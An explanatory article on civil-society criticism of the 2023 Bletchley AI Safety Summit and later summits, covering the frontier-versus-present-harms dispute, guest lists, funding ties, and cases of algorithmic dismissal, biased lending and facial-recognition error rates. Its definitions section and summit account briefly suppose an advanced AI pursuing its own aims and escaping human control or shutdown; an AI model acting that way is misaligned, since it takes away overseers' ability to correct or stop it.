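# Civil-Society Criticism of AI Safety Summits: Existential Risk and Present-Day Harms

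## What are the AI summits, and how did existential risk come to lead the first one?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and a smaller number of campaigners discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have since held summits, and Switzerland will hold the fifth. Each host sets its own agenda, and later hosts have replaced the word "safety" in the first summit's title with "action" and then "impact".

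The British government devoted the first summit to severe risks from the most capable AI models. Some of the people who build these models think the technology could cause human extinction. Shortly before the summit, unions, human-rights organisations and digital-rights groups told the prime minister in an open letter that this was the wrong priority when AI was already causing harm in workplaces and welfare offices. They had three complaints, which can be judged separately: governments were discussing the wrong harms, the wrong people were attending, and the summit would produce nothing binding.

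| Summit | Date | Host | Official theme | Attendance | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park (AI Safety Summit) | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI | About 100 | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul (AI Seoul Summit) | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders by video, ministers in person | Seoul Declaration |
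| Paris (AI Action Summit) | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Action on AI | Over 1,000 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi (AI Impact Summit) | February 2026 | India | Impact of AI | 600,000 recorded | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva (Geneva AI Summit) | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Still to come | Still to come |

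The attendance figures come from Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). They are not directly comparable, because Britain admitted a short list of invited guests, while India was the first host to let in people without an invitation. The date and theme for Geneva come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The declarations are political statements. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for Bletchley, told MPs that the declaration agreed there created no formal obligations. Companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are promises that no law enforces. At Seoul, 16 companies undertook to identify, assess and manage the risks of AI, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

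### The terms of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, defined it as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the best that exist. According to the government's discussion paper for the summit, the term in 2023 mainly covered the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It excluded powerful systems with one narrow skill, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

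The label "frontier" was contentious from the start, partly because of how industry defined it. An industry body set up by four companies in July 2023 defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excludes everything already on sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called the label "an undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. The government's definition, "match or exceed", covers the leading chatbots but not the simpler software that sorts job applicants or flags benefit claims.

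Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual example is a system far more capable than people that pursues its own aims and that nobody can switch off. Catastrophic risk is the wider class of very large harms, including those that don't threaten the species. For example, a terrorist could use a chatbot to plan a biological attack that kills many people. Present-day harms are those that AI and automated decision systems already cause, as when a fraud-detection program wrongly flags a claimant and the benefits office stops her payments.

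Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as unions, charities, rights groups and campaign groups. It includes groups whose sole purpose is to prevent human extinction, so part of the dispute over Bletchley was between civil-society groups.

### From a light touch to a summit

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a "pro-innovation" strategy that was in place by 2022, before Britain took an interest in extinction risk. Ministers told existing regulators to regulate lightly and to deal with the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The release of ChatGPT late that year raised doubts about whether this was enough.

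Two public appeals followed in the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with extreme risks, asked every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures.

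"Pause Giant AI Experiments" raised concerns besides extinction. It first asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate fulfilling jobs, and then whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. It objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a concern similar to those of many later critics of the summit, and called for new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Its first reference is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Still, its central demand concerned models that nobody had yet built. It explicitly did not call for a pause on AI in general, so existing hiring and benefits systems would have kept running.

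The second appeal was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The press release also called for action on harms that people around the world were already suffering, but the signed sentence did not mention them.

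Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the same three chief executives in Downing Street earlier in May to discuss subjects ranging from disinformation and national security to existential threats. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced the summit. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited the experts' warning. Apart from Sunak, it quoted only company executives, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British AI firm Faculty. Much of the text promoted Britain as a place to do business, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were opening London offices and that Palantir had chosen the country for its European AI headquarters. The summit's scope was still fairly open, as it would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems".

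Clifford, an investor who was advising Sunak on AI, had given a television interview that same week. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within* (2023) reports that he distinguished near-term dangers, such as new recipes for bioweapons and large cyber-attacks, from existential ones, and called the near-term dangers "pretty scary". According to some headlines, he had predicted that AI could kill many people within two years. He replied that those headlines did not reflect his views, according to the magazine of the IET, a British engineering institution.

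Later in June the government put another investor, Ian Hogarth, in charge of a new Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million in funding. That spring, Hogarth had published an essay warning of "God-like AI" that might escape human control. In September the government renamed his group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

### The government's reasons for a narrow scope

The summit's scope was open in June, but by October it had narrowed to two categories of risk. The UK government's introduction named misuse, in which someone uses AI to help with a biological or cyber-attack, and loss of control, in which advanced systems stop following human intentions. The same document defined AI safety very broadly, as preventing any kind of harm, including psychological and economic harm, to individuals as well as nations. This definition did not require a narrow agenda, so officials chose it.

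The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in that introduction either. It mostly describes catastrophic risk, with existential risk as the extreme case of losing control. Campaigners who feared extinction noticed the difference. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, written for the group Control AI before the Bletchley meeting, praised the focus but said that for an "adequate" result governments had to at least acknowledge that continued frontier development threatens extinction and agree in principle to limit it. The declaration did neither. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, quotes its reference to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and a passage saying that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy also need attention.

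Officials gave several reasons for the choice, and the first was the speed of AI development. Clifford explained this to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit (*Oral evidence*, 2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected developers to spend 10 to 100 times as much on models released in 2024. He said that neither the government nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do. He added that companies lacked the secret knowledge to test for the worst biological and cyber threats, and that competition would push them to release models early. Hogarth had made a related case to the House of Lords in September. He said that when he took the job he found only one researcher with a machine-learning background in the department, and that he wanted the state to stop relying on companies "marking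 their own homework".

Another reason was division of labour. In its introduction, the government said that misinformation, bias and mass automation were best addressed through existing international processes and national policy, and pointed to work at the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that nobody had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that officials explained the scope in much the same way. In *AI Safety Summit*, the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch disputes the premise that frontier risks had been neglected, saying that plenty of well-funded organisations already worked on them, often with links to the companies.

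The international half of the government's argument has held up fairly well. The Council of Europe later produced the first treaty on AI, a convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Britain helped to negotiate it. The domestic half is weaker, because national policy in 2023 was the light-touch approach described above. The government left bias to existing regulators, which ministers had told to intervene lightly.

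The last reason was size. The government said that two days of useful discussion required a limit of about 100 participants, and it offered everyone else workshops beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute.

The summit's agenda was a little wider than its scope. Clifford told MPs that one session dealt with risks from integrating AI into society, and that government researchers had demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious career advice when the user seemed to be working class. He counted bias as a safety risk and rejected the split between long-term and short-term dangers. His colleague Emran Mian, a senior official, said that the divide between civil-society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction was "massively oversold". But Clifford conceded that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and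 that the governments present still disagreed about whether discrimination and unequal economic effects belong under "safety".

### Who advised, and who paid

In the weeks before the summit, journalists and campaigners investigated who was funding the new concern with extinction. They linked much of the money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement ranks AI catastrophe among its highest priorities. Fortune (2023) relayed a Politico report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation tied to the movement, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced several new policy groups to the same circle of donors, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Two years later, an Open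 Philanthropy spokesperson answered similar charges by telling Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks and that it paid for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

None of that reporting concerns London. The British case rests mainly on The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), an investigation by a campaign group that called Hogarth's taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". It profiled four men:

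- Paul Christiano, a taskforce adviser, had led a research team at OpenAI. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million, and shared a house with its executive director.
- Clifford had co-founded an investment company, Entrepreneur First, whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.
- Bengio, another adviser, ran a Montreal institute that had received $10 million from Google since 2016.
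- David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

The Citizens put its case as a series of questions and printed no answers from the four advisers it profiled. It lists specific ties but infers influence from them, without showing that any of the men changed a decision. The inference is more plausible for some than for others. Krueger's and Christiano's funders did want governments to worry about extinction. It is less obvious why Google's money would have made Bengio want the same, unless talk of extinction helps the big companies shape the rules, which is the argument about regulatory capture. The profiles also omit two other advisers whom Hogarth named to the Lords, the head of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. Their presence fits the emphasis on bioweapons and cyber-attacks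 at least as well as effective altruism does.

Sunak announced the summit before the government had named Hogarth or his advisory board, so the board could not have prompted a summit on AI safety. The May meeting with the three chief executives and Clifford's advice both came early enough to have played a part. The board was in place by September, while officials were settling the agenda, and may have helped narrow it.

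*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a UK government register, lists stakes he held in four companies within the taskforce's remit: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from any later rise, and gave up any personal profit from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had money in.

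Those terms dealt with Hogarth's shareholdings and had no bearing on whose expertise the taskforce sought. Baroness Harding raised that issue with him on 12 September, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), pointing out that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience, saying he was eleven weeks into the job and would announce more members in due course.

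## What did civil-society groups object to at Bletchley Park?

On Monday 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 signatories sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British organisations coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have a say over the data and AI systems that affect them. Later that week, some of the civil-society guests at Bletchley Park published their own statement. They asked for laws, which the open letter had not mentioned, and were politer about the summit's subject.

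### The open letter

The TUC published the letter in full and named the leading signatories, including the human-rights organisations Amnesty International, Liberty, ARTICLE 19, Privacy International and Access Now. The leading signatories also included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group. The 100 signatories included both organisations and individual academics and campaigners, though the coordinators sometimes described them all as organisations.

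Unions gave the letter much of its weight. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* lists the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million members, and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, with 12.5 million. These figures overlap because the AFL-CIO belongs to the international confederation, and they don't measure members' views on existential risk. Two individual signatories had advised the British government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had been interim chair of a data ethics advisory board that ministers disbanded that September.

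The signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities whom AI affects most, and that the government had involved civil society only selectively. They wanted an "equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed. They argued that policymakers would not get a full picture of AI without hearing from the people exposed to its harms. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, gave the example of hiring and firing, where AI was already making decisions about people who had no part in the discussion.

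They called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". They contrasted these risks with harms that millions of people already felt, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predictive policing. They objected to the balance between the two, but did not ask Sunak to drop extreme risks altogether. In Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija similarly asked that "speculative discourses" about existential threats not lead the meeting.

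"Remote" fairly describes only part of what the government planned to discuss. Nobody in 2023 had a system that could escape human control, but misuse was a more immediate risk. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants concluded that models of GPT-4's class already made cyber-attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers.

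Some signatories also criticised the host government. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias on a huge scale. ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, pointed out that the policing minister was pressing police forces to double their use of retrospective facial recognition, in which software searches recorded images for a suspect's face. It implied that the government's attachment to surveillance explained its choice of guests, but offered no evidence for this.

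The letter's signatories objected that the corporations building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules for those systems. They counted the growing power of a few technology companies among the present-day harms, because it was squeezing out small businesses and artists. In their view, the summit should have addressed this market power and given those companies less say over its agenda.

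The letter's signatories also wrote that tackling today's harms successfully "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". They did not explain how. If they are right, governments would not have to choose between the two sets of risks, and a government that fears catastrophe should start by tackling the harms from hiring software and benefits systems.

### The statement from inside the summit

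After governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a group of civil-society guests published the statement that the AI Now Institute hosts on its website. Seven of its twelve signatories are organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group. The other five are individual researchers, including Alondra Nelson, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had chaired one of the summit's sessions. The AI Now Institute had also signed the open letter, so the critics inside and outside the summit overlapped.

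The guests gave the reasoning that the letter had left out, which was that society would be unprepared for future problems without the laws, institutions and powers needed for present ones. They wanted governments to enforce existing law first, then add mandatory independent testing, legal liability, redress for injured people, and sanctions that regulators could impose. For example, a regulator that could demand test results from the maker of a benefits system would have some of the powers and habits it needed to demand them from the maker of a chatbot.

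This is persuasive for such general powers but less so for specialised knowledge. Checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and, as Matt Clifford told MPs, secret information that companies do not have. Enforcing discrimination law would not provide either. The guests' argument supports starting with present-day harms, but a government that fully accepted it could still need a separate team for weapons.

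They set three priorities for any international effort, including the national institutes that governments were then announcing:

1. Researchers should study AI in the places where people use it as well as in the laboratory. They should also ask whether AI is the right tool for the task at all.
2. Research meant to inform policy should be independent of industry, and regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access to data and models. The guests wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework".
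3. Governments should not wait for more research where they already know what to do. The guests thought the existing evidence of harm was enough to justify compulsory transparency and testing.

The last of these is a reply to Sunak, who had asked in a speech on 26 October how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. That is a reasonable question about the next generation of models, but it does not explain the delay in regulating software whose faults researchers had been documenting for a decade. Marsh made the same distinction for AlgorithmWatch in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*. He accepted that thinking about novel risks was "not, in and of itself, a bad thing", but held that existing harms called for adherence to human rights, which required no innovation.

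The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI and biotechnology, might have been expected to defend the summit's focus. Instead, it signed a text that treats action on current harms as groundwork for dealing with later ones. The wording probably helped. The guests did not call frontier risks speculative or remote, and they asked governments to regulate "the full range of risks". They also wanted compulsory testing and independence from industry, as do people worried about catastrophe. But the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, the charities behind the two public appeals of spring 2023, were also on the guest list, and neither signed.

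Press coverage may have made the statement sound harsher than it was. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that its signatories accused the summit of doing the world a disservice. The published version contains no such charge, although the signatories did write that governments must do better than the day's discussions suggested. Signatories went further in interviews. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, said they had worried that a narrow focus on long-term harms "might distract" from urgent work on people's rights. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said the main conversations had left out the workers who label data to train AI. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who did not attend, thought even a longer list of risks would help companies too much. She wanted regulation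 to start from people's rights, and she was suspicious of a risk-based approach because companies were ready to accept it.

Not every non-profit guest was disappointed. The chair of the session on national policy came from the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and campaign groups. In the Partnership's *UK AI Safety Summit*, she described the period around the meeting as a "welcome spotlight" for people who had worked on responsible AI for years.

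### Who was on the guest list

The UK government's final list, dated 31 October, names 120 participating governments and organisations: 27 governments, seven multilateral bodies such as UNESCO, 40 under industry, and 46 in a single category for academia and civil society.

By a rough sort, only 18 of the 46 organisations in the combined category were civil society in the ordinary sense: non-profits, think tanks and foundations. Another 24 were universities, learned academies or academic research institutes. The other four were a British state research agency, a human-rights commission of the African Union, an Abu Dhabi government laboratory and the research arm of Cohere, an AI company.

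| Academia and civil-society names on the guest list (rough sort) | Number |
|---|---|
| Universities, academies and academic research institutes | 24 |
| State, intergovernmental and company bodies | 4 |
| Non-profits, think tanks and foundations | 18 |
| Trade unions | 0 |

Among the 18, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Mozilla Foundation work mostly on rights and present-day harms. At least as many, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, work mainly on extreme risks. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the groups invited did not all care about a single category of risk, and the list supports his claim.

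It also confirms the letter's main point. No trade union was invited, and neither were the three organisations that coordinated the letter or the five human-rights organisations named above. Critics of algorithmic discrimination had a handful of places, but people who could speak for workers under algorithmic management had none.

In the Commons on 9 November, Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked Donelan, the technology secretary, why she had excluded the creative industries. She repeated the government's argument about size, replying that in a two-day summit on the frontier "not everybody could be engaged and attend", and pointed to the meetings held beforehand, according to the debate transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Scottish MPs complained in the same debate that she had left out the devolved governments.

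Tech Monitor quotes Clifford as writing that a summit "narrowly focused on frontier risk" should invite the companies building the most powerful models. He denied that this let the big firms shut out competitors. His rule explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind were there, but not why Sony, Samsung, Salesforce and the defence company Helsing were, since none of those four was a leading developer of such models.

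The limit of about 100 participants was also flexible. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150, so ministers could have invited a union official.

The UK government counted 24 events in its wider consultation before the summit, and ministers attended most of them. Participants broadly accepted the frontier risks on the agenda but also raised bias, disinformation and job losses, which they did not tie to the most advanced models. The named partners included the trade body techUK and the British Standards Institution, but no union or rights group. Critics spoke at the AI Fringe and other meetings outside the official programme.

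Two summit participants shared the concern raised in the letter. According to Computer Weekly's review of the first day, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, said she wanted more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, told the closing session that inclusivity had come up "again and again" and that the conversation needed to be everybody's.

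### How much of the agenda went to companies

Industry had 40 places, 20 of which went to organisations headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Some companies were represented more than once, as Google and Google DeepMind were listed separately, and so was the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body Google had set up with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

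Companies mattered most on the second day, when Sunak met a smaller group. Clifford told MPs that this session had its own invitation list and included nine developers. Seven had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the organisers added Mistral, a French company that releases open models, and Elon Musk's xAI. In the main agreement on safety testing, the nine companies agreed at this meeting to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Civil-society representatives were in the room, according to the chair's summary, but the deal was between companies and states.

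Critics saw the deal as companies negotiating the rules for their own products. Officials saw it as ending the companies' monopoly on testing, which Hogarth had criticized to the Lords as "marking their own homework". The civil-society guests made the same complaint, as did van Huffelen after hearing the companies describe their safety policies. The guest list and published records show who attended but not who drafted the agenda, so they do not establish whether companies influenced the choice of topics.

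### What the summit discussed and what governments signed

The UK government's programme for the first day had eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks, with one each on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and harm to society such as election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. No session description mentions work, welfare or policing, although much of the open letter is about them. Even the session on harm to society concerned frontier models, a narrower category than the software the letter's signatories had in mind.

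The discussion went beyond the programme. Participants in the session on national policy agreed that existing risks needed attention as well as emerging ones, and those in the scientists' session called for more work on the risks of current models. According to the UK government's notes, ministers on the second day discussed AI-generated disinformation ahead of the many elections due in 2024.

Schaake chaired the session on society. Her notes describe the risks of known frontier models as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants in the session on loss of control concluded that current models did not present an existential risk, though they could not rule one out for future models. Both conclusions entered the official record on the same day, but they used "existential" in different senses. The summit chair's summary later weakened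 Schaake's finding to a suggestion that societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat".

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses present-day harms first. In it, 28 countries and the European Union noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection, among other issues. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), written by one of the letter's coordinators, acknowledged that the declaration recognised many existing uses and harms before turning to frontier AI.

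The declaration recognised present-day harms in one paragraph but directed its follow-up work at frontier risks. The governments welcomed work in other forums on rights, bias and privacy, and resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks" through existing bodies. On frontier AI, they resolved to intensify their cooperation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies to deal with them, and they backed a research network and further summits. The word "frontier" occurs eight times in the declaration, "bias" and "privacy" occur once each, and workers and unions are not mentioned.

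The chair's summary came closer to the critics' position. It reports that participants on both days wanted governments to tackle current harms "with the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks, and that they worried about AI amplifying discrimination. It also records that they disagreed about which risks should come first. According to the summary, the UK's new AI safety institute would examine social harms, including bias, along with the most extreme risks. But the British government wrote the summary alone, as a record of what people had said, so it didn't commit any other country to anything.

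### The US vice-president's speech

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with existential threats in the usual sense. She said that cyber-attacks and bioweapons made with AI could endanger the existence of humanity, and that these threats demanded global action. She then asked whether harms already happening were not also existential, such as for an old man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, or for the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Her other examples were a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit photographs, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

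None of these is an existential risk in the strict sense. Harris used "existential" loosely, which makes the word less useful to governments, since they need a term for harms from which humanity could not recover. But she also argued that "AI safety" should cover everything from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities, and that proposal doesn't depend on how she used the word. The British government had published a similar definition but set it aside when it chose the summit's agenda.

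The speech helped the critics because Harris, who attended the summit the next day, could not be dismissed as an outsider. Connected by Data repeated Politico's observation that her remarks echoed those of civil-society groups. Harris also announced that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. She called the voluntary commitments of American companies a first step and said that, without regulation, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing.

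### The argument over legislation

Some summit participants supported the civil-society guests' demand for enforceable rules. According to the chair's summary, several thought that governments would eventually have to put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Van Huffelen said the day had convinced her that governments needed "to regulate as fast as we can". The testing agreement was also voluntary. Clifford told MPs that the companies had entered it in good faith but could in theory walk away the next day.

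Matt Rodda, for the Labour opposition, asked Donelan in the Commons what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, or if a new one never joined. She did not answer directly, but said that a British law would take about a year, while the next models would arrive within six months, and that the government needed to understand the risks before setting rules.

Donelan's argument was about frontier models. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, congratulated her on the summit but asked about the "here-and-now risks" of AI already in use. In March the government had said it expected to legally require regulators to have regard to its AI principles, which include fairness, but the King's Speech two days earlier had not included such a bill. Ministers had kept bias off the main agenda at Bletchley partly because domestic policy was dealing with it, and Clark was asking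 what had become of that policy. Donelan agreed that Britain would "eventually have to legislate" but said there was no need to rush.

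## Which present-day harms did they mean, and how well are these documented?

The two civil-society statements published around the Bletchley summit listed harms but described no cases. The open letter named dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. The guests' statement, which the AI Now Institute hosts, added automated decisions about benefits and claimed "a decade's worth of evidence" for harms of this kind. Courts, regulators and independent testers have since examined several of these harms. Their findings show more clearly that a system broke the law or made errors than how many people it harmed.

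### Dismissal by algorithm

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers' accounts. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The GDPR bans letting a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect someone's life. The case began in 2020, when a French human-rights association complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

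Uber's software monitored how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for taking a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Persistently low ratings led to permanent removal, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The French regulator CNIL explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch fine was based on the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions between 2018 and 2022.

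Uber disputes this and said it would appeal. It says that people reviewed every permanent removal, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records that a Dutch court had already rejected a similar defence in 2023, finding that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic. That October, the month of the open letter, Uber incurred €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling.

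The Dutch authority's finding concerns procedure. Drivers lost their income before anyone had checked the accusation, but nobody has established how many had cheated. The size of the fine doesn't indicate this either, because the authority calculated it from Uber's turnover. The figure of 126 comes from Uber and covers one year and one reason for removal. Human Rights Watch describes similar practices at American platforms in *The Gig Trap* (2025) and in several countries in *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026). It draws heavily on workers' accounts, which explain how such systems work but not how often they go wrong.

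None of this required frontier AI. A simple rule can remove a driver whose average rating falls below a set level. Detecting a suspicious detour may take machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past examples. The conduct the Dutch authority punished began four years before ChatGPT was released.

### Biased lending

In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the company scored people who wanted to refinance their student loans. Staff chose the variables and weights that they thought would predict who would fail to repay. Until September 2017 one variable was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former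 students default on their loans.

An applicant with a perfect repayment record could therefore lose points because of where she had studied. A lower score meant a higher interest rate or a refusal, and the attorney general alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be charged more or refused. The letter's example of a postcode is similar because the lender judges a person by a fact about her neighbours. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay.

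American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. Earnest's staff chose these from a drop-down menu that left out some of the factors in the score, so they sometimes gave the wrong reason. The attorney general also alleged that the company had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups.

Earnest denies all of this and admitted nothing in the settlement. No court tested the evidence, and neither document gives the number of applicants affected. The attorney general also criticised the human underwriters, who until 2018 could overrule the score and, for example, give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the software was less fair than the underwriters. The original model was a simple points system, but the agreement counts it as artificial intelligence because its definition covers any algorithmic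 tool that Earnest used for automated lending decisions.

Similar cases have since become harder to bring under federal law. The allegation about colleges rested on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if they were unintended. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 does not authorise such claims. The rule took effect on 21 July, and it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* quotes Jesse Van Tol, a fair-lending campaigner, who expects discrimination to be "much tougher to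 prove". Massachusetts also relied on its own consumer-protection law, which the federal rule does not amend.

### Facial recognition

British police search more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that match an image of a suspect, such as a CCTV still. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The software scores how similar two faces are and returns the photographs that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold produces more candidates and more false matches.

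The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, as the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* describes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates (how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns somebody else) that the laboratory found at a lower threshold.

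| Group | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

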